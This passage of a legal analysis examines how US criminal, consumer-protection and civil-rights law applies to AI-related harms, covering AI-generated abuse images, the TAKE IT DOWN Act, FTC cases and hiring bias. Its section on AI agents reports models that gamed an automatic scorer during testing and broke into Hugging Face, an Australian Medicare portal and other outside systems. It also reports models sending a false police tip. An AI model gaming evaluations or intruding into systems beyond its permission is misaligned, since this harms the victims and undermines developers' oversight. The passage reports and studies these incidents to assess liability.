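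That concession determined which law prosecutors could use. They charged him under section 1466A of the federal criminal code with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and separately with transferring obscene material to a child under 16. Section 1466A applies even if the child does not exist, but prosecutors generally have to prove that the image is obscene. A work is obscene under the Supreme Court's test if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

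Anderegg asked the court to dismiss the possession charge under the First Amendment. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may ban the sale of obscene films but has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house", what he may watch. In 1990 the Court refused to extend that protection to sexual images of real children, because circulating them harms the child again and demand for them encourages more abuse. In 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, it struck down a ban on computer-generated images that "appear to be" of minors, because no child was harmed in making them. Congress wrote section 1466A the following year to target obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect outside the home.

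The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit agreed on 25 August 2026, in an opinion law.co reprints as *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The government had argued that offenders use generated images to groom children, that the images encourage abuse, that a ban would help shrink the market for real images, and that investigators can no longer tell generated images from real ones. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002. They admitted to "some concerns" about the precedents now that software can produce images almost indistinguishable from photographs, but wrote that "we are not free to redraw them ourselves". Two of the three judges separately urged the Supreme Court to reconsider its 2002 decision, according to Techlicious.

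The last of the government's arguments has become much stronger since the Supreme Court rejected it in 2002, when computer graphics were far cruder. If an expert cannot tell whether the child in a picture is real, a defendant can claim that the picture is synthetic, and the prosecutor may struggle to prove otherwise.

The ruling limits prosecutors less than the headlines suggested. Anderegg still faces the other three charges, and anyone who possesses such an image must have either made it or got it from somewhere. After the trial judge's decision, Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* argued that prosecutors still had enough options, because the judge had let the production charge stand even though the alleged production took place at home. Receiving an image is also a separate offence. In Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie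 Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a First Amendment challenge from a man whom a jury had convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children.

Cases involving real children are simpler. An Ohio man who used AI to turn pictures of children he knew into abuse images, and who also distributed images of real abuse, was sentenced to 14 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison for using AI*. The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that altered pictures of identifiable children harm those children, and it left the ban on such pictures in place. Existing law is therefore strong against someone who uses AI to make abuse images from a photograph of a real child. It is nearly as strong when the child is wholly invented, except that in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, where the Seventh Circuit's decisions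 bind federal trial courts, possessing such an image at home is not in itself a federal crime.

### A website that sold fake identity documents

A Ukrainian developer was prosecuted for running OnlyFake, a website that used AI to generate fake identification. A federal judge in Manhattan decided that the year he had already spent in jail was enough punishment and let him go home, as Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports.

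Federal identity-document law is well suited to prosecuting a business of this kind. It is a crime to knowingly produce or transfer a false identification document, and prosecutors do not have to prove that a customer used it to cheat a bank. The same statute bans equipment for making false documents, and for more than two decades its definition of that equipment has included computer files and software. The software must be "specifically configured or primarily used" for making identity documents, so the ban could cover a site devoted to fake IDs but not a general image generator.

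In the terms of the voice-clone case, the developer of OnlyFake was a deployer and possibly also the developer of the underlying model. Prosecutors can therefore charge a supplier who designed or sold an AI tool for crime, without any rule on how companies build models. Perault's comparison with hammers leaves out this possibility, which is compatible with his position. Many states make it a crime to possess burglary tools with intent to use them, even though lawmakers do not license hammer factories. The small voice-over company is harder to prosecute because most of its customers make videos. A prosecutor would have no obvious charge against it unless it knew what the caller was planning.

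### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Obscenity and harassment laws did not cover every sexual deepfake of an adult. Cyberstalking requires repeated acts, so one post by a stranger might not qualify. States had spent more than a decade passing laws against sharing intimate images without consent, and in 2022 Congress gave victims a right to sue in federal court, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains. But many of the state laws were written for genuine photographs. By 2025 almost every state had some law on deepfakes, though their coverage varied widely, and Ohio had none aimed specifically at them.

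Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The Act is a clear example of use-based regulation because it creates new crimes for publishing intimate images and requires the websites that host them to remove them, but imposes no duties on anyone for training a model.

The main offence is using an online service to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers genuine images and "digital forgeries", which include images made with AI or any other technology. If the victim is an adult, the prosecutor must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. Harm includes psychological, financial and reputational harm. If the victim is a minor, the prosecutor must show that the publisher intended to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. The maximum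 sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish is also a crime, with slightly lower maximums when the image is a forgery.

The Act still does not cover someone who makes a deepfake but never publishes it or threatens to do so. A forgery must also look authentic to a reasonable person. The first woman in the Strahler case could tell that the pictures of her were fake, because they were glossy and the body was not hers. A stranger might well have believed them, but a defendant with worse software could argue that the images failed this test. Strahler pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether his images met it.

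Strahler became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. He admitted the forgery count, the two cyberstalking counts and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used more than 100 web-based models, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years, according to Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026).

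The forgery count carried at most three years, so at least twelve of the fifteen years in Strahler's sentence must have come from offences that existed before the Act. Local police had charged him twice in early 2025, and he had gone back to harassing women each time. The case is fair evidence for the claim that existing law covers most harm. The Act would matter more against a man who posted one fake picture of one colleague, because prosecutors could charge him with little else.

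Federal prosecutors have not yet brought cases of that kind. In May 2026 they announced charges against two other men in New York. One had allegedly posted deepfakes of famous women on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. The other had allegedly published about 113 albums depicting at least 50 women, some of them made from high school yearbook photographs. Beck concludes that the Act has been useful against the most prolific offenders but that its effect on ex-boyfriends and classmates is unclear. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warn that prosecutions are becoming harder.

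The government has also used the Act against websites. In June 2026 it seized the web addresses of two sites that published fake nude images of famous women, including politicians and several countries' first ladies. Italian authorities had alerted the United States to the sites, and American investigators shared evidence with France, where police arrested a man in Nice on French charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States seizes domain names*. Seizing an address takes a site offline even when its operator lives abroad, though the operator may open another site.

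Platforms that host material from their users had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request the removal of intimate images. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down, along with any identical copies it knows about. The FTC enforces this duty and can seek up to $53,088 for each violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). Online speech advocates object that 48 hours is too short to check a complaint, so platforms may remove lawful material and people may file false requests to silence others. The deadline will probably cause some wrongful removals, since a platform risks a penalty for leaving an image up and risks little by taking one down. A longer deadline, however, would give images more time to spread.

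Enforcement began with warnings. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) reports that the FTC told twelve sites that use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes to comply immediately or face legal action. The FTC objected that the sites gave people no way to request the removal of images appearing there, but said it had not formally determined that anyone had broken the law. It does not appear to have sued or fined a platform under the Act since then. A nudify site could satisfy the removal duty by adding a complaint form and still keep producing the images. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their stores.

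### Heavier sentences for using AI

Some legislators want to punish a crime more severely when the offender used AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025. Dunn said "our laws must keep up" with the technology (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials*, 2025).

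The bill is milder than its title suggests. It raises the maximum fines and leaves the maximum prison terms where they are:

| Offence | Current maximum for an individual | Maximum under the bill if AI assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Mail or wire fraud | 20 years; usually $250,000 | 20 years; $1 million |
| Bank fraud | 30 years; $1 million | 30 years; $2 million |
| Money laundering (most cases) | 20 years; $500,000 or twice the sum laundered | 20 years; $1 million or three times the sum |
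| Impersonating a federal official | 3 years; $250,000 | 3 years; $1 million |

Even the higher fines would often make no difference. Federal judges can already fine an offender twice what the victims lost, so a fraud that cost them $500,000 can bring a $1 million fine. The man who took the grandmother's $9,000 could face a larger fine under the bill, but he may have no money to pay it, and the fine would go to the government, not her.

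Lieu called for "harsh punishments" for using AI to clone voices, create fake videos and doctor documents when he introduced an earlier version of the bill with another colleague, according to MeriTalk's *House Bill Would Boost Penalties for AI-Driven Fraud*. His argument has some force, because a cloned voice can fool a sensible person who checks whether the caller sounds like her grandson, and one offender can now try the same deception on thousands of families. The law also already punishes the choice of tool in other crimes, notably by adding prison time for carrying a gun during a violent crime.

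But a gun makes it more likely that somebody will die, while AI may add nothing to the harm. The bill's phrase "with the assistance of artificial intelligence" would cover a swindler who used a chatbot to correct his spelling but not one who hired an actor to imitate the grandson, although the grandmother would lose the same $9,000. As ordinary office software comes to include AI, almost every fraud will involve it, and the higher maximum sentence will become the normal one. Federal sentencing guidelines already recommend longer terms when an offender steals more or harms more victims, and those factors account for most of the extra damage that AI makes possible.

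Treating the use of AI as an aggravating factor in itself also fits poorly with the view that AI is no excuse, which rests on the principle that the tool should not matter. A better-aimed law would add punishment for impersonating a real person or targeting large numbers of people, by whatever means. Any increase would still affect only offenders whom the police catch, and judges would not have to impose the new maximum. Federal law allows up to 15 years in prison for producing false driving licences, but the judge in the OnlyFake case imposed a sentence of one year.

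## When an AI agent breaks the law and nobody meant it to

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in or knew it was happening, whereas Steven Kramer chose to send his robocalls and James Strahler chose to send his fakes. A person who hacked the company the same way would almost certainly face charges, but prosecutors may have nobody to charge here, because the main federal hacking law requires somebody to have intended the intrusion.

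### What the agents did and when it came out

OpenAI had relaxed its models' usual safeguards to test how well they could exploit security flaws. The experts who wrote the test problems thought a few might be impossible. The agents soon found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly, then put most of their effort into making those answers look legitimate to the automatic scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations, reached these conclusions after examining the records at OpenAI's request. About 700 agents took part, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

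The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models and datasets, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

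OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. It found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an error had left some test environments connected, as Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish explain in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr.

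An earlier breach took longer to become public. In June, an OpenAI agent obtained public and non-public files from Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, a government health website (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in late September and said that, as far as the government then knew, the agent had not accessed any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the breach, but *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the Australian government too. An official inquiry was to examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*,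 2026).

Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents accessed data from the U.S. Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website. American prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over any of these incidents. In early September, Sabin's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) described Washington as slow to respond.

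### The hacking statute, element by element

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (govinfo, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*). Of its several offences, the one that best fits the Hugging Face incident is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information.

| What a prosecutor must prove | The Hugging Face incident |
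|---|---|
| A person or company is responsible | OpenAI qualifies. An AI agent does not, because it is not a legal person. |
| Access to a "protected computer", which covers almost any machine on the internet | Probably yes, since people and companies access computers through software all the time. |
| No authorisation | Yes. Hugging Face had not agreed to let the agents in. |
| Information obtained | Yes. The agents reached internal datasets and credentials. |
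| Intent to gain the access | Probably not. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted it. |

The Justice Department's policy makes the last element even harder to prove, because prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the intrusion, the facts that made it unauthorised. OpenAI's staff learned those facts about a week later. Johnson reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, said he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under current law.

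The Act's other offences don't solve the problem:

- Computer fraud requires intent to defraud. The agents tried to fool a scoring program, but nobody at OpenAI was trying to cheat Hugging Face.
- Sending harmful code is a crime under one clause only if the sender meant to cause damage.
- Entering a non-public federal computer can be an offence even if the intruder takes nothing, but the entry has to be intentional.

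In June, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases involving AI. Cohen and colleagues suggest that, partly because of this order, companies may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier. This overstates the order's effect, because a president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first but cannot remove a statute's requirement of intent.

Other crimes have the same gap. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police during testing. Someone who knowingly misleads the police can often be prosecuted, but here a prosecutor would have to find a person who knew the tip was false.

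### Looking for intent elsewhere

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified about the Hugging Face breach on 30 September before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, the result "would read like a criminal indictment". He is right, because a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But the substitution also supplies the missing element of intent. Courts can find intent in an employee and attribute it to the employer, but they have no equivalent rule for software.

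Lawyers have suggested several ways around this, which are easier to compare in a smaller case. Suppose a travel agency in Denver tells an AI agent to find the lowest rate a hotel chain has offered anyone, and the agent breaks into the chain's booking system to look.

The doctrine of innocent agency holds a guilty person responsible for an act that someone else performed. An adult who sends a small child to take a wallet is guilty of theft, although the child is not. Federal law similarly punishes anyone who "willfully causes" another to do something that would be a crime if he did it himself. If the agency's owner had told the AI agent to break in, he would be guilty, whether a court called the agent an innocent helper or a tool. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's analysis, reaches the same conclusion. But an owner who only wanted a cheap room is not guilty,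 so the doctrine doesn't apply to him.

Recklessness seems more promising. Cohen and colleagues point to a clause that punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage. They argue that it could be reckless to give a highly capable model hacking tasks with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. That plausibly describes what OpenAI did. The company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

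But this clause still requires the access to be intentional, even though the damage can be reckless. Damage could also be hard to prove, because the Act defines it as impairing data or a system, and an agent that only copies files may not impair either.

The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same weakness, because the defendants in them intended the access and OpenAI did not. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. Morris did not direct each step or mean to cause such damage, but he wrote the program to enter computers he had no right to enter. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case, a carmaker's remote software update allegedly damaged a customer's car. Porsche sent the update deliberately, though it had not meant to damage anything.

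A court can also treat a defendant as knowing something he deliberately avoided finding out, which lawyers call wilful blindness. It could treat the Denver owner as knowing about the break-ins if he suspected them and switched off the agent's logs to avoid finding out. Alston & Bird think the doctrine could matter when a company avoids asking how its agents get results. OpenAI's monitoring was plainly inadequate, but bad monitoring is carelessness unless somebody chose not to look. Wilful blindness can establish knowledge, but that may not be enough for an offence that requires intent.

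Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim it did not know what its agents might do. After a second, third or fourth, he thinks, a company must at least be acting knowingly. This argument is weak for the breaches described here, because the Medicare breach came before the one at Hugging Face, and Anthropic discovered its incidents only by reviewing old records. Knowing that agents sometimes hack is also different from knowing that they are about to, and criminal lawyers would usually call the first recklessness. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger against a company that ran the same test again, with the same faults, after July 2026.

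A person in charge can be guilty of some crimes without intending them. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and $250 fine of John Park, the president of a national supermarket chain, because rats had contaminated food in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the contamination. This doctrine depends on the food safety law, which does not require proof of a guilty state of mind for such offences. The hacking law requires intent, so a court could not convict the head of an AI company under it merely for being in charge.

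Australian prosecutors may find it slightly easier to prove that a company intended an offence, because the federal criminal code allows a court to attribute intention to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. They would still struggle to apply this to a breach that nobody at the company knew about.

### Civil claims

Victims of hacking can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for damage or loss caused by a violation. They face a lower standard of proof than prosecutors, but they must still prove that the defendant violated the Act with the same mental state. The Act also expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software. It is therefore little help to a victim who can prove only that OpenAI was careless.

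The law works better when a company knows where its agent is going. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser logged in to customers' Amazon accounts and shopped for them. The customers had agreed and supplied their passwords, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A federal court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Alston & Bird observe that the court applied ordinary rules on computer access and did not consider whether a person had directed each visit. This helps Amazon, which could show that Perplexity had received a clear refusal, whereas Hugging Face never had the chance to refuse.

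Hugging Face might do better with a negligence claim in a state court, where it would not have to prove that anyone intended the breach. If Hugging Face sued in California, OpenAI could not argue in its defence that the AI had acted autonomously. Hugging Face could still have trouble recovering purely financial losses.

Ohm prefers civil law for much the same reason. At the hearing he said that the need to prove intent could limit criminal law, but that state tort law, including negligence, and the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices could hold AI companies accountable. He called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He still wanted new legislation. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he proposed a right to sue developers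 and deployers under the hacking law when an AI agent commits a cyberattack, and strict liability for serious physical injury or death. The hacking law already allows civil suits, so the first proposal would change little unless it also removed the need to prove intent.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more pessimistic. Stanciuc reports his warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is convincing for crimes that require intent, though less so for compensation, because a victim who can prove carelessness may have a claim. But if a company took every reasonable precaution and its agent still broke into a hospital's computers, Weil could be right that no one would be criminally liable or owe the hospital compensation.

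### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill by Hawley and Chris Murphy, would fill the gap by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bill's terms.

An operator, the person or company running the agent, would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that the agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. This summary combines knowledge and recklessness and leaves some doubt about how they fit together. If the operator must know that the agent will cause damage, the bill would add little to existing law. If the operator need only run the agent knowingly and disregard the risk of a break-in, the bill would remove the obstacle in the Hugging Face case. The second reading is closer to what Hawley had announced, which Roll Call describes as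 liability for "reckless deployment".

A developer would be liable in the same two ways if it failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is normal in a civil suit but severe in a criminal law, particularly as Murphy said that executives could go to jail. A developer that tests its models for hacking ability, as OpenAI did, would find it hard to deny knowing about it. A developer that never tested could say it did not know, but would then have to argue that it had no reason to know. Without the "should have known" standard, the bill would reward developers for not testing.

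The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could both bring cases. State enforcement would matter if the federal government were reluctant to act against AI companies it regards as essential to competition with China. Several Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stressed this competition at the hearing, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards.

The bill is at an early stage and does not appear to have reached a vote. Accounts differ on whether the senators have introduced it. Hawley's press release of 1 October, which Targeted News Service carried, used the word "announced". Graham reported the same day that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. Even if it passes, the constitutional ban on retroactive criminal laws would prevent prosecutors from applying its new offences to the breaches of 2026.

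Bailey doubts that changing the law would help, because computer crime statutes are supposed to be neutral about technology. This is a good objection to a law about AI agents alone, but Congress could meet it by punishing anyone who recklessly releases software that breaks into other people's computers. That would cover both AI agents and programs like Morris's.

Supporters of use-based regulation could easily accept the operator rule, since it concerns what someone does with an agent. The developer rule is harder to classify. As the sponsors describe it, the bill is about liability for hacking incidents, so a developer whose agents never hack anyone would not have to file a report or ask for permission. On that reading, the rule imposes liability after harm and does not regulate development. But safeguards must be in place before a break-in, so to avoid prosecution a developer would have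 to judge before release how well its model can hack and what limits are reasonable, and a jury might later disagree. In practice, the developer would do much of the work that a testing rule requires, and a startup might well prefer such a rule because a regulator would tell it in advance how much is enough.

Congress could leave out the developer rule and still cover incidents like those at Hugging Face and Medicare. OpenAI was running its own agents, so it was the operator as well as the developer, and a court could judge how it ran the test without examining how it had trained the models. The developer rule matters when someone other than the developer runs the agent. If the Denver travel agency had no reason to expect a break-in, the operator rule would not apply to it, and the hotel chain would have to bring its claim against the developer.

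### The White House warning of 9 October

Trump and his advisers preferred existing law and voluntary promises. On 29 September, the day before the Senate hearing, AI executives met at the White House and signed a commitment to certain safety values. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted to be sure that such promises were "not just empty declarations".

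The tone changed ten days later, when Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and other unintended actions by its models. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by demanding that companies disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It said it would not tolerate late notification, inadequate repairs or a failure to take responsibility, and threatened unspecified consequences, according to Eastland.

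The task force named no statute, and a White House statement cannot by itself create a crime or a general duty to report. According to 葉, Ohm had told the Senate that current law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or hostile groups exploit them. Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, but its prosecutors would still need an offence to charge. The administration probably has more practical influence as a large customer for AI, since it can make life difficult for companies that want its contracts.

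Prosecutors would have a better chance against a cover-up, since people hide things on purpose. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an ongoing FTC investigation into Uber's security by concealing a hack. But an AI company that faces no investigation, and whose agents have taken no personal data, might not break any federal criminal law by keeping quiet.

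## Consumer protection, civil rights and competition cases

The need to prove intent makes a hacking charge against OpenAI very difficult, but it is a much smaller obstacle in consumer-protection, civil rights and competition cases, most of which are civil. The FTC, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs have all used general statutes against companies that sell or use AI, often successfully. Since 2025, however, the federal government has read some of those statutes more narrowly.

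### What counts as deceptive or unfair

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and every state has a similar law. Unfairness and deception have separate legal tests.

A practice is deceptive if a company says or omits something that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and if the point is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, reviewed the case law on this test in comments to the FTC.

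A practice is unfair under the Federal Trade Commission Act if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing false.

Suppose the voice-cloning company promises on its website that nobody can clone a voice without the owner's permission, but customers only have to tick a box saying they have it. A professional narrator reads the promise and uploads a sample of her voice. The promise is deceptive even if nobody misuses the recording, because it misled her about something that mattered to her decision.

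The grandmother never saw the website, so the FTC would do better to argue on her behalf that the lack of checks was unfair. Her $9,000 loss is a substantial injury, and she was never a customer, so she could not have avoided it by choosing another company. The third condition is harder to meet because cheap voice-overs benefit thousands of video makers. The FTC would have to show that a real check, such as making each customer read a random sentence aloud, would prevent enough fraud to justify the trouble.

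### False claims about AI

Deception is usually easier to prove, because investigators can compare what a company advertised with the evidence it had. Four of the five cases in Operation AI Comply, which the FTC announced in September 2024, were mainly of this kind:

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | It sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product matched a human one | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers and a ban on unsupported claims |
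| Ascend Ecom | It promised thousands of dollars a month from online shops run with AI; customers lost at least $25 million | A court halted the business and put it under a receiver |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | It charged up to $35,000 for "AI-powered" shops that earned little or nothing | The same |
| FBA Machine | It guaranteed income from shops with AI pricing tools; customers lost more than $15.9 million | The same |
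| Rytr | It sold a tool that generated false customer reviews | A ban on selling review-writing services, with no payment |

The three online-shop schemes would have been just as fraudulent without AI. DoNotPay was a closer test, because the company had a working chatbot and the dispute was over how good the chatbot was. The company told customers they could "sue for assault without a lawyer", but it employed no lawyers and had never checked the chatbot's work against a lawyer's. It also offered to find hundreds of possible legal violations on a small business's website using only the customer's email address. All five commissioners supported the case, and the FTC finalised the order in early 2025.

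Texas used its own deceptive practices law in the same way. In September 2024 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' records for at least four large hospitals. Pieces had advertised that its software produced severe "hallucinations", or false statements, less than once in 100,000 summaries. Paxton alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed that for five years it would explain how it calculated such figures and warn customers of known risks.

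Paxton could act without waiting for a wrong summary to injure a patient, so the law against deception can prevent some harm. But regulators would find it much harder to use that law against a company that sells equally unreliable software without making specific claims about it.

### Rytr and the suppliers of tools

The commissioners split 3–2 over Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a "Testimonial & Review" option. Subscribers typed a few words and received a detailed review, often with specifics they had not supplied. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, but it did not accuse Rytr of posting any. It relied on the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, under which a company violates the Act by giving others the means to mislead the public. It also called the service unfair, arguing that large numbers of fake reviews would hurt both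 shoppers and honest sellers. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the complaint alleged that the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews.

In December 2025 the FTC, by then down to two commissioners, reversed itself with Rytr's consent. One of the two was Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024 and had since become chairman. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites President Trump's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review its past orders and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The commissioners also concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation at all. By their account, courts and the FTC have recognised at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for deception by its customers:

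- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material, which sellers then use on consumers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive. A product with a legitimate use does not qualify.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive people.

The commissioners found that Rytr fitted none of these. It had not written marketing material, an honest customer could use the tool to draft a review and then correct it, and the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any deception. On unfairness, they found that the complaint neither adequately alleged injury nor seriously tried to weigh the tool's benefits. They repeated Ferguson's warning that the theory would apply equally to the makers of "pencils, paper, printers" and anything else a false advertiser might use. Perault makes the same argument about hammers, and the FTC has now adopted that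 reasoning in interpreting its own statute.

The commissioners had a good point about the evidence, since the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review. They were less convincing about what Rytr had reason to know. A subscriber who generates ten thousand reviews is very unlikely to be writing honestly, because nobody has tried that many products. Rytr could see the numbers in its own records. The FTC could have looked for the published reviews before deciding there was no case.

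Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), another law firm's analysis, treats the decision as ruling out cases based mainly on speculation about what customers might do. Suppliers can still be liable in the three situations above. The voice-cloning company would not violate the Act merely because a caller used its service for fraud, but it might if a bank had reported the caller's account and the company let him keep using the service. A website that sells only fake identity documents would probably count as inherently deceptive.

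This result suits people who want the law to punish users and leave toolmakers alone, but it makes enforcement harder. One order against Rytr removed the review tool for every subscriber. Without that order, the FTC has to find the businesses that post fake reviews and bring cases against them one at a time, under a rule that took effect in October 2024. The agency still has some interest in intermediaries, and in September 2026 it asked for comments on whether to update its impersonation rule to address advertising systems that help scams spread.

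The reversal also shows that an FTC settlement is an unreliable precedent, because the agency can later reopen the order. A lawyer at Frankfurt Kurnit (2025) counted more reopened orders in 2025 than in any earlier year.

### Disparate impact

Civil rights law covers deliberate discrimination and, in some fields, disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high school diploma for its better jobs. The requirement excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that the jobs required a diploma.

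Suppose a warehouse company uses AI to choose whom to interview. The software invites 120 of 400 men, or 30%, and 45 of 300 women, or 15%. The women's rate is half the men's, well below the four-fifths threshold that federal agencies have long used as a rough warning sign. The software marks down gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have raised children. In court, the company would then have to show that a gap predicts how well someone does the job. Even if it can, the women may win by showing that the company refused to adopt another method that would work as well with less effect on women.

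Nobody at the warehouse decided to reject mothers. The software found a pattern in the records of past employees, and the managers may not have known about it. A law that required proof of a discriminatory motive would have the same gap as the hacking statute. Disparate impact avoids this gap because liability depends on the results of the practice and the reasons for it.

Massachusetts used the theory in July 2025 against Earnest Operations, a student lender. Attorney General Andrea Campbell alleged that one of its models scored applicants partly on the average default rate at the college they had attended. Applicants could therefore get worse terms because other people had defaulted, and the state alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to be penalised. Campbell also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for such effects and had automatically rejected some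 applicants because of their immigration status. She brought the claims under the state's consumer-protection law and federal lending law. Earnest denied wrongdoing, paid $2.5 million and agreed to test its models and keep written policies for them.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important private case concerns who is liable for a biased hiring tool that one company builds and hundreds of others use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, which was not the employer for any of those jobs.

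Federal employment laws cover an employer's "agent" as well as the employer, and Mobley argues that employers had delegated part of their applicant screening to Workday. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed that argument to proceed. She distinguished between software that takes part in deciding which applicants advance and a spreadsheet that only sorts them as an employer directs, and she saw no reason to treat screening by AI differently from screening by a person. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, so the case depends on disparate impact.

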